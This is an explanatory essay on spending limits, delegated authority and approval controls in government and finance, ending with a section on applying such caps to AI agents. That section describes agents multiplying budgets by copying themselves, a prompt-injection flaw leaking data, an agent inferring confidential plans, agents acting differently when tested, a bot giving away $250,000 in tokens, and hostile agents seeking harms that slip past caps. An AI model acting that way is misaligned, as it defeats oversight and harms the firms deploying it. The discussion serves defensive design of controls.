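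Federal officials need available funds as well as the authority to sign a contract. The Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit or spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an officer with a $1 million warrant and $200,000 left in the budget cannot lawfully sign a contract that commits $500,000.

British departments similarly need both money voted by Parliament and the Treasury's consent to spend it. The Treasury gives most of this consent in advance, through a letter that sets limits for each department. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) contains the current rules, which form part of its handbook *Managing Public Money*. Departments set limits for the agencies below them in the same way, generally no higher than their own.

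Much of the handbook is about how to measure a purchase against a limit. Departments must count the cost over the whole life of a project, including tax, and assume that they will use every option in the contract. Suppose a department with a £25 million limit wants software that costs £4 million a year with tax, on a five-year contract with an option to extend it by two years. The department must count all seven years, or £28 million, so it needs the Treasury's consent. If a purchase falls under two limits, the lower one applies. If costs later rise past the limit, the department needs consent for the whole project, including the part it has already paid for.

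Spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" always needs the Treasury's consent, however small the sum. Repercussive means likely to create costs or expectations elsewhere in government. A department that pays one employee an unusual £5,000 benefit, for example, may find that thousands of others ask for the same. A limit on the amount would not catch this, because the first payment is a poor guide to the eventual cost. However, the test depends on judgement. Buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but might be novel for the Department for Transport.

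A department that forgets to ask for Treasury consent can get it afterwards, but only if the Treasury would have agreed at the time and the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. Where a statute requires consent, spending without it cannot be made lawful later. Silence from the Treasury does not count as consent.

Sub-delegation can multiply spending authority if the limit applies to each purchase. Suppose a director who may approve purchases of up to $100,000 gives ten managers the same power. No single purchase can exceed $100,000, but the managers can now commit $1 million in an afternoon by making one purchase each. To keep the total where it was, the director also has to divide a budget among them.

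### Split purchases

GSA's cards have one limit on each purchase and another on the monthly total. The payment system automatically declines any purchase that would exceed either limit, and an agency can also block categories of seller.

Cardholders may not split a purchase to get under a limit. In GSA's example, Joe needs a hundred widgets that together cost more than his single-purchase limit, so he asks the shop to ring them up as two sales. This breaks federal procurement rules, which count all the parts of one known need as one purchase. The rules also bar several cardholders in the same office from each buying part of what the office needs, and bar an official from paying month by month for a service whose known annual cost is over the threshold.

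The payment system checks amounts and sellers, but not what a purchase is for. It would approve both of Joe's payments, just as an exchange accepts both halves of an order that was over its size limit. The monthly limit restricts how much he can spend this way. With limits of $10,000 per purchase and $30,000 per month, Joe could split a $28,000 purchase but not a $40,000 one, unless he spread it over two months or asked a colleague to help. To catch him, an auditor has to add up purchases across dates and cards and then find out what they were for. Two orders of printer paper a week apart may be a split purchase, or the office may have run out.

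Auditors can also look for bunching, an unusual number of purchases just below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10,000, and an agency made about 40 purchases in each $500 range between $7,000 and $9,500, 110 between $9,500 and $10,000, and 15 in the next range up. The range just below the threshold has about 70 more purchases than the lower ranges would suggest. Officials may have split larger purchases or left something out of an order to stay under the threshold. Sellers who know the threshold may also have set their prices just below it.

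A change in a spending threshold helps to show whether the threshold causes purchases to bunch just below it. The Federal Register (2025) announced that the federal micro-purchase threshold, below which officials can buy with little formality, would rise from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. If the extra purchases then moved to just below $15,000, the threshold would be the likely cause. Another explanation, such as a popular product that costs $9,900, might account for them if they stayed just below $10,000.

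Even clear bunching just below the threshold would not show that the public had lost money. An official who trims $200 from an order to avoid weeks of paperwork may have saved money, but one who splits a contract to keep it from a cheaper competitor has wasted it. Comparing prices on either side of the threshold doesn't show whether bunching wastes money, because officials partly choose which side a purchase falls on, and those who work to stay below it may be better or worse buyers than the rest.

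### How high a limit should be

An official usually knows more about what a job needs than the person who sets her limit, but she may want to spend more than it needs. Deciding how much discretion to give her is what economists call the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström studied it for cases in which the person setting the limit cannot pay the official to choose well. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later worked out when a simple cap is the best rule.

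In a standard example, the right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $100,000. Only the agent knows θ. She wants to spend θ + b, so b measures her bias towards spending. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and θ. With no cap, the agent always overspends by b, and the loss is b². If the principal sets the amount without consulting her, the best choice is ½, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

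Now suppose the principal lets her spend anything up to c, where c is between b and 1. If θ is below c − b, she spends what she wants and the loss is b². If θ is higher, she spends c. The expected loss is

(c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The slope of the expected loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. If b is at most one half, the best cap is therefore 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

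| Agent's bias b | Best cap | How often she reaches it | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss if the principal decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap works by replacing the agent's choice with the average need on the jobs where it binds. When b is 0.4 and the cap is 0.6, she spends 0.6 whenever the need is above 0.2. Needs between 0.2 and 1 average 0.6, so she spends too much on some of those jobs and too little on others, but the right amount on average. This prevents most of the overspending. It also makes little use of what she knows, so the result is only slightly better than if the principal had decided alone.

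When b is 0.1, she overspends by only 0.1. The best cap stops her on one job in five and lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.010 to 0.009.

Setting the cap too low is a much bigger mistake with an agent like that. A cap of 0.3 raises the expected loss to 0.117, which is more than ten times the loss with no cap and worse than if the principal had made every decision. A cap of zero produces a loss of 0.333, about twice what even the agent with a bias of 0.4 would cause if she could spend freely.

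In practice, the agent might be a thief, who would not stop at a fixed amount above what the job needs. The example leaves out this possibility, and it gives the agent no way to ask for more money when a job needs it. An authority matrix allows such requests by sending larger purchases to a manager for approval, but the manager may be slow or have his own aims.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

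*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on what happens when officers depend less on such approvals. The experiment, run with the government of Punjab in Pakistan, covered about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought goods for public offices and needed approval from monitors elsewhere in the government. It shifted authority from the monitors to one group of officers, gave a second group performance pay, gave a third both, and left the rest as before. Because officers were assigned at random, comparing the groups avoids the problem with comparing purchases on either side of a threshold.

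Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall, but it worked where the monitor did not cause delays.

This pattern makes sense if delay was a large part of the problem. An officer offered a bonus for low prices can do little to earn it while the monitor delays her purchases. If the monitor is prompt, the officer can act on the bonus, and reducing the monitor's power achieves less. Records of how officers spent their time fit this account. Those with more autonomy spent longer on purchasing, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

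An earlier version of the paper, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2019), describes this as an agency problem. The monitors an organization appoints to control its agents are themselves agents, and their interests may also differ from the organization's. A monitor may get into trouble for approving a bad purchase, while somebody else bears the consequences of a late approval.

In *Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary for general readers, the researchers argued that requiring advance approval is probably doing more harm than good in many places, and that governments should consider giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that this can work for the purchases it covered, but weaker evidence about rare, very large frauds. If one officer in 5,000 would use the extra freedom to steal a fortune, an experiment with 600 officers would probably include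 no such officer. A government could reasonably drop advance approval for office supplies and keep it for large contracts.

### British limits that were too low

The British Treasury came to a similar view of its own approvals. In 2023–24 the housing ministry could spend up to £10 million on a project from its day-to-day budget without Treasury approval. The Treasury found that this limit left 94% of the ministry's activity subject to approval, which often added six weeks or more. It found no evidence that the extra check was worthwhile. The tax authority had to pass up to 40 approval and assurance points for eight linked programmes to modernise its digital systems and dealings with the public. Decisions on the high-speed railway HS2 could go through up to nine months of reviews that changed little, and the project still went badly.

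Some checks almost never changed the outcome. In 2024 the Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests to hire contractors for more than £1,000 a day. Departments may not have submitted requests they expected to fail, so this doesn't prove the check was useless. But a reviewer who always agrees gives the department a reason to feel less responsible for the decision. The Treasury thought overlapping approvals had made it hard for Parliament to tell who had really made a decision.

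In April 2026 the Treasury sent departments new letters, most with higher limits, according to HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026). The Treasury also replaced many smaller limits with criteria. Under HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance* (2026), a department can pay compensation in a one-off case if, among other things, its lawyers think it has at most an even chance of winning in court and the sum is no more than a court would probably award. A case that fails any of the criteria goes to the Treasury. This system sorts payments by how unusual they are as well as by size, but it relies on departments to apply the criteria honestly.

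### The one-dollar limit

The United States moved in the opposite direction in 2025. In February, GSA set a $1 limit on all of its own employees' card accounts and asked 15 other agencies to cut back their cards and limits too (GSA, 2025). On February 26, an executive order froze federal employees' credit cards for 30 days. The freeze was part of a cost-cutting drive by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which reported that about 24,000 cards had been deactivated.

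A $1 limit blocks nearly every purchase but keeps the account open, so an administrator can quickly raise the limit. GSA called it a common way to reduce risk. That is fair for a card nobody uses, because an idle card with a $10,000 limit is a theft risk and lowering the limit has no downside. There were earlier signs that agencies had been careless about limits. HSToday reported that a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 727 of 787 accounts lacked the documented levels of authority needed to tie spending limits to what people had to buy.

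Applying the same limit to cards in daily use, however, disrupted work. One federal employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said an order was on hold while staff asked other offices to share anything they weren't using. Fortune also reported that the Army could not pay the genealogists who trace relatives of soldiers missing since the Second World War and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The military needs DNA from those relatives to identify remains. The Defense Department told civilian employees to cancel future trips, and those already travelling to come home as soon as feasible (Air Force Times, 2025).

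The order exempted cards used for disaster relief, and the Economic Policy Institute lists the military, law enforcement and immigration officers among the other groups exempted. Agency heads could exempt more in consultation with DOGE. The Defense Department nevertheless cut its civilian employees' travel cards to $1, with exceptions for travel that directly supported military operations or a permanent move. The genealogists' work also got an exception, but only after the freeze had interrupted it. When the default is to block everything, someone has to identify and request each necessary purchase, and an office that buys an obscure service may be the last to get an answer.

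The formal freeze ended on March 28, but pressure to keep limits low continued. GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to go on reducing their cards to the minimum they needed. From August, agencies had to report monthly how many cards had limits above $1. GSA withdrew the guidance in January 2026.

Audits since then have not shown whether the limits prevented any misuse. The Social Security Administration's inspector general found that the agency had failed to file its required reports on card violations for 2025. The agency blamed the reorganization of its card program after the executive order (SSA OIG, 2026). It filed a report in March 2026, during the review, that recorded no misuse. That could mean the controls worked, there was little misuse to prevent, or nobody found it.

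GSA applied the limit more selectively, keeping each employee's travel card at $1 unless the employee had an approved travel authorization. Its inspector general, GSA OIG, counted this as an additional control, rated the travel card program's overall risk as low, and planned no audit of the program for 2026. The rating used data from 2024, before the change, so it doesn't measure the new limit's effect. The design is still sensible, because approving a trip also opens the card for it and the traveller doesn't need a separate exception.

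### Three approvers with the same mistaken belief

After a costly error, organizations often add another approver. Citibank already had three approvers for the payment it made on August 11, 2020. It was the agent that passed loan payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to Revlon's lenders, and it meant to send them only $7.8 million in interest. East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports that it also repaid the whole loan of about $894 million, which was not due until 2023.

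Perhaps the only way to pay interest to these lenders in Flexcube, the bank's software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the loan, according to INSOL Europe. The principal was then supposed to go to an internal "wash" account. But Flexcube sent any payment to outside parties by default, according to the law firm Cadwalader, and the staff did not override that default properly.

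Under Citibank's "six-eye" approval procedure, a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver did a final review, as Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes. All three missed the error because, according to the ruling in the Southern District of New York's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, they shared a false belief about which boxes they had to fill in to keep the principal inside the bank.

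Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss 1% of errors, and adding a third will cut that to 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a misunderstanding that everyone in the department shares, two reviewers will both miss about 5.3% of errors, and adding a third will cut that only to 5.0%. Adding reviewers who have the same training and see the same screen does almost nothing to reduce the shared misses.

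Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. In February 2021 the district court let them keep it, partly because it found that they had no reason to suspect a mistake when the transfers matched what Revlon owed to the penny. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, holding that the lenders should have been suspicious because the debt was not yet due and the circumstances were so unusual (Mayer Brown, 2022). Citibank settled with all ten that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

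An automated check would have had a better chance of catching the error than a fourth reviewer. The principal came out of Citibank's own funds, so software could have compared the money leaving the bank with the money Revlon had sent for the lenders, and held the payment because it was over a hundred times larger. The SEC similarly suggested that Knight Capital compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Neither comparison requires anyone to understand the fault. Citibank could also have reversed Flexcube's default, so that a payment stayed inside the bank until someone chose to send it out. A clerk who misunderstood the boxes would then have delayed a payment instead of sending out the bank's money.

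## Which of these controls carry over to AI systems

If the coffee firm replaced its trader with an AI agent, it could keep her 150-tonne limit and the check on each order, because neither depends on who or what sends the order. But AI agents also write software, answer emails and search company files, and it is much less obvious what to count when limiting those activities.

### Who draws the comparison

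In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod treats Knight Capital as a warning to firms that deploy AI agents. Knight had signs of trouble, but no mechanism that halted trading in response. The essay recommends deciding in advance what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may carry out with approval, and what it may never do. For example, an agent that compares suppliers should not be able to sign contracts by default. The essay also warns that agents gain powers gradually, as staff connect another database or automate the last manual step.

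Q McCallum compares agents to rogue traders such as Nick Leeson. McCallum worries less about a single error than about a long run of hidden ones, such as an agent inventing sales orders until someone checks them. McCallum suggests a narrow scope of authority, human approval for more than ten orders an hour, and occasionally replacing an agent with a new one. Banks similarly make traders take holidays, because a fraud may surface when the trader isn't there to maintain it. Rotation probably works less well for AI, because the replacement may be a copy of the same model with the same blind spots, much like Citibank's third approver.

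Some researchers have built such limits into trading agents. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. Software outside the language model checks every order against caps on trade size, total exposure, and bets tied to the same event. It also closes any position that has lost too much, and blocks new ones once the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak. The paper keeps these limits out of the model's instructions because earlier research found that models follow written risk guidance unreliably. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), on cryptocurrency agents, also enforces its caps where orders leave the system. It tightens them when markets are volatile or there are signs that an outsider has slipped instructions to the agent.

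*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and found that they often mentioned hard limits and kill switches but "rarely specified" them in enough detail to reproduce. The newest studies have begun to do so, but there is still little published evidence on which designs work best.

### The bot that gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde. On February 20, 2026, he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that its instructions included "make no mistakes". Strangers then created a token named after the bot, and the bot ended up with 5% of the supply. Two days later, someone on the social network X asked it for 4 SOL, about $300, to pay for medical treatment. The bot instead sent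 52.4 million of its tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. Pash blamed a session reset that erased the bot's memory of its own state.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000, but that figure is uncertain because selling 5% of all the tokens in existence would probably have pushed the price down.

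A $1,000 cap on each transfer, enforced by a program the bot could not change, would have blocked the payment whatever had caused it. A limit on spending the original $50,000 would not have blocked it, because the bot gave away tokens it had acquired later. A check on the bot's holdings would have needed to read the balance from the blockchain, the public record of transfers, because the bot's memory had just failed. Citibank could ask for its money back and go to court over it, but blockchain payments are irreversible, according to the OECD's record, so a control that detected the transfer a minute later would have been too late to recover the money.

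### Counting something that tracks harm

A position limit reduces losses because a trader who holds half as many tonnes of a commodity loses half as much when its price falls. A spending cap works the same way for an AI agent that can only buy things. For other actions, the harm depends much less on how many the agent takes. A single email may do far more harm than 1,000 others.

meelod counts this among the limits of the comparison with finance. A trading program does a few kinds of thing, while the right limit for an AI agent might concern messages, spending, access to data or irreversible actions, depending on its job. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, gives an agent four budgets: for tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The risk budget requires that

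P(the action breaks a rule) ≤ ε

where ε is a small probability. A meter can count tool calls, tokens and seconds, but someone has to estimate the probability. This budget therefore has the weakness of a VaR limit, because a model that underestimates the risk lets more through.

One reply is that finance never found a single unit either. The bond dealer had four limits, and the coffee firm's authority matrix has different rules for a loan guarantee and a roaster of the same value. A firm could likewise cap what it can count and require permission for the rest. This works if the firm can sort actions into kinds beforehand, but it works less well for an agent whose value lies in finding unlisted ways to do a job.

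### Gates and records outside the agent's control

Most of the damage a trading agent can do requires an order to reach the exchange, so it can be blocked at that one point. A general-purpose agent may have a web browser, an email account and the ability to run code, and it could do damage through any of them. It might also find a password in a file, or persuade a person to do something it cannot do itself.

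A firm can close most of these routes by giving the agent no passwords of its own and passing every request through a gateway, as AWS does with its Cedar rules. Some brokers have confined customers' agents to separate accounts or barred them from wallets, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. Persuasion is harder to meter, but the people an agent might persuade have spending limits too. If the agent talks the coffee firm's clerk into ordering a $60,000 roaster, the purchasing manager still has to approve the order. Spending limits don't apply if it talks the clerk into reading out a customer's phone number.

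The firm also needs records that the agent cannot edit. Kerviel's false trades deceived his managers because they relied on a system he could write to, and an agent with permission to change company files may also be able to change the records the firm relies on. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) calls for controls at the point of execution and for complete records that reveal any tampering. Qi and colleagues list such records among the standard safeguards for agents. A bank or the company that supplies the model usually has the best record of spending, but the firm still has to compare that record with its own. Khan points out that a budget program counts the usage a supplier reports, and that the report may be incomplete if the user cancels a response partway through.

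AI systems can meet this requirement quite well, because software can log every request, including the ones it refused. The log shows what the agent did, but the agent's explanation of why it did it is weaker evidence. meelod notes that an agent can give a plausible reason for a bad action, as Kerviel did for months.

### Adding up the copies

A trader who wanted to split a position among five companies had to set up those companies, but an AI agent with the necessary access can start a hundred copies of itself in minutes. If each copy has its own $5 budget, together they can spend $500.

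Khan's software prevents this within one program by treating a budget much like cash, which an agent can divide or hand over but not duplicate. A programmer who accidentally lets two sub-agents spend the same budget gets an error before the program runs. The software doesn't control spending outside that program, so a firm also needs a cap on the account that pays for everything.

Nobody can do this across firms. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the effect of agents on markets depends less on their intelligence than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. Even if every firm kept its own agents within their limits, thousands of copies of one model could sell the same shares at once, a risk that also worries the Bank of England. The CFTC's aggregation rules would not normally help, because unrelated firms that use the same model do not own or control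 each other's accounts. A company that runs a model for its customers could at least count the copies, but no one can count the copies that people download and run themselves, which makes the total even harder to see than Amaranth's positions on two exchanges.

### Stopping safely

Many AI systems can stop more safely than a trading program. An agent stopped while summarising documents leaves a half-finished summary, whereas the coffee firm's program left 180 tonnes unhedged. A firm can therefore reasonably stop such an agent on weak evidence.

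The advantage disappears when an agent changes things that other people depend on. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old one as it goes. If someone stops it halfway, neither database is complete. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall an email it has sent or cancel a program it has scheduled to run overnight. meelod therefore argues that a firm needs to know where an agent is running, which passwords it holds, what it has changed and which other systems to freeze.

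Engineers can often make a task safer to stop. For example, an agent that is moving records could copy them all first, let a person check the copy, and only then delete the originals. The review of network agents uses budgets to mark the point at which an agent must stop, hand the problem to a person or reverse its changes. If a task can't be made reversible, such as a payment on a blockchain, the check has to come before the action.

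### Who bears the loss and who answers for it

Knight Capital's shareholders bore most of its loss, and the firm had enough equity to cover it. Brokers that let customers connect AI agents similarly rely on the customer's own money to cover losses. At Robinhood, an agent trades from a separately funded account. Coinbase also gives the agent a separate account and lets the customer limit its capital and the size of each trade. If the agent cannot borrow or sell short, the most it can lose is the money the customer has put in plus any gains.

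Finder read the terms of five such platforms, and all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The insurance that protects American customers when a broker fails does not cover an agent's bad trades. This is harsh on a customer who misunderstands the risk, but somebody can at least absorb the loss. The approach does not work for an agent that exposes a hospital's patient records, because the patients never agreed to bear the risk and the hospital cannot restore their privacy by paying them.

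Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Joe Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, points out that market manipulation law requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law review note on insider trading, finds that existing rules do not cover all the risks from AI systems, but that firms could still be liable.

Rules that require controls largely do not depend on intent. The SEC penalised Knight for lacking adequate checks, without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. A law could likewise hold whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for its limits. Such a law would deter a large bank more than a small company, because the small company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. The agent itself, unlike a trader, has no career to lose and cannot be imprisoned, so a firm should not expect it to stay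 within a limit that isn't enforced.

### A research agent with three caps

Suppose the coffee firm asks an AI agent to find a way of roasting that uses less gas. The agent can order laboratory tests, run simulations on the firm's 50 rented machines and email suppliers. The firm gives it three caps, which all its copies share:

- Money: $5,000 for purchases and for the fees of the language model it runs on.
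- Computing time: 2,000 machine-hours, which cost the firm $2 each.
- Machines: no more than 20 at once.

The agent can therefore cost the firm at most $9,000. Even if it runs 20 machines day and night, its computing time lasts 100 hours, so staff have about four days to notice a pointless simulation before the cap stops it.

| What goes wrong | Which cap applies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps ordering useless tests | Money | $5,000 |
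| A simulation gets stuck in a loop | Computing time | $4,000 |
| The agent takes machines that other staff need | Machines | 20 of 50 machines |
| The agent emails a secret recipe to a competitor | None | The recipe is no longer secret |

A 300-word recipe is about 400 tokens, so writing the email costs one cent if the model's supplier charges $25 per million tokens. The money cap would allow half a million such emails, and a cap low enough to prevent one would prevent the agent from doing anything else. Limiting how much text the agent sends would not help much either, because a limit that allowed a ten-page report to a laboratory would also allow the recipe.

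An outsider could cause the leak even if the agent had no intent to harm the firm. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

The firm could keep the recipe where the agent can't read it, which is a better control than any of the three caps, but an agent can sometimes work out a secret from material it is allowed to see. CIO's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026) describes a test of an IT support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and a staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, using only requests that the rules allowed, it had pieced together a planned reorganization that nobody involved was cleared to discuss. The coffee firm's laboratory tests might likewise reveal the roasting temperatures.

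The firm could also cut off the agent's network access and have a person send its messages. This would stop the agent from sending the recipe by itself, but would also slow the agent down. It would protect the secret only if the person recognized the recipe in a table of temperatures.

### Setting a limit for a harm that has never happened

A firm can calculate a sensible limit for a trader. Suppose the coffee firm can afford to lose $150,000 in a month, and the largest monthly fall in the price of coffee over the past 20 years was 20%. At $5,000 a tonne, a fall of that size costs $1,000 a tonne, so

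Limit = affordable loss ÷ loss per unit in a bad month = $150,000 ÷ $1,000 = 150 tonnes

The next fall may be larger than any in the past, but the firm has 240 months of prices and knows how much capital it has. It does not need to know much about the trader, because the loss per tonne depends on the price of coffee. The same calculation works for a new employee or an AI agent. This is useful for AI agents because *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) found few audited records of AI systems investing real money.

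Neither number exists for the leaked recipe. The firm cannot set a number of leaks it will tolerate, because a single leak destroys the secret. It also has no price history to consult, so it has to learn about the agent itself.

If the agent completes n tasks without a leak, and the tasks are independent and equally risky, then the chance of a leak per task is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 tasks without a leak, the bound is 0.3%. A firm that sets the agent 10,000 tasks a year could still have about 30 leaks a year. To show that it should expect no more than one leak in ten years, the firm would need 300,000 tasks without a leak, which would take 30 years.

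It would also have to start again whenever the agent changed. meelod points out that a new model, a new tool or a supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour, so an earlier approval may no longer hold. American bank regulators seem to have found the pace of change a problem too. The blogger quintona reports in *Agent Risk Management* that when they revised their guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing.

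Simulated tasks could supply the numbers more quickly, provided they resemble real ones and the agent does not behave differently when it recognizes a test. Blocked attempts also provide evidence. If the gateway refuses 40 attempts to send confidential files in a month, the firm learns about the agent's behavior without losing those files, but it learns little about leaks the gateway cannot recognize.

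When there are no useful data, the last resort under the Basel rules is to assume the maximum possible loss. A firm could similarly assume that an agent will misuse any access it has, and grant only the access whose misuse the firm could survive. This rule gives a numerical limit for money, but for the recipe it means refusing access altogether. That may be the right answer, but it is no longer a useful cap.

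### Can a cap guarantee safety?

There is a good argument that a resource cap can sometimes prevent an AI agent from causing a particular harm. If training a dangerous new AI model takes at least a million machine-hours by any method, an agent that can never use more than 10,000 in total cannot train one, however clever or hostile it is. An invariant like the one for the position check can show that the agent's use never exceeds the cap, without anyone having to understand its goals or predict its behaviour. Testing cannot provide the same assurance, because an agent might behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

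The guarantee assumes that every method an agent might use, including methods nobody has invented, needs at least a million hours of computing time. If better algorithms halve the time needed each year, a million hours will fall to 10,000 in less than seven years, and the same cap will no longer protect anyone. Some harms, like the leaked recipe, need almost no resources.

A capable agent with harmful aims would look for harms that need little computing, because a cap on computing time does not prevent them. The trader with a VaR limit similarly chose trades with rare but disastrous losses because they used up none of the limit. An agent might also get access to machines that the firm does not meter, for example by persuading someone to lend it an account. A proof that an agent stays within its cap is therefore good evidence about the firm's computing bill, but much weaker evidence about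 the agent's safety.

Finance may also make numerical limits look more useful than they would be elsewhere. In the essay, meelod takes seriously the objection that markets are unusually easy to measure, while a biased hiring decision or a misleading medical summary may do slow damage that nobody puts a price on. meelod answers that finance offers AI governance useful questions, such as who owns each limit and what happens when something goes wrong, rather than a template. This narrower claim is sensible, but it gives up the most attractive feature of a position limit, which is that the limit holds even when nobody has thought of the right question.

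Caps are easier to justify as one layer of protection. They cost little, work against malfunctions as well as bad intentions, and can slow an agent down enough for people to notice a problem. Gong expects AI agents in finance to work under supervision and within constraints for the near future, which would leave people to handle what the caps miss. Zhu and Cai want controls proportionate to an agent's authority to trade. By that standard, the coffee firm could let its research agent spend $5,000 unsupervised and still have someone read every email it sends outside the firm.
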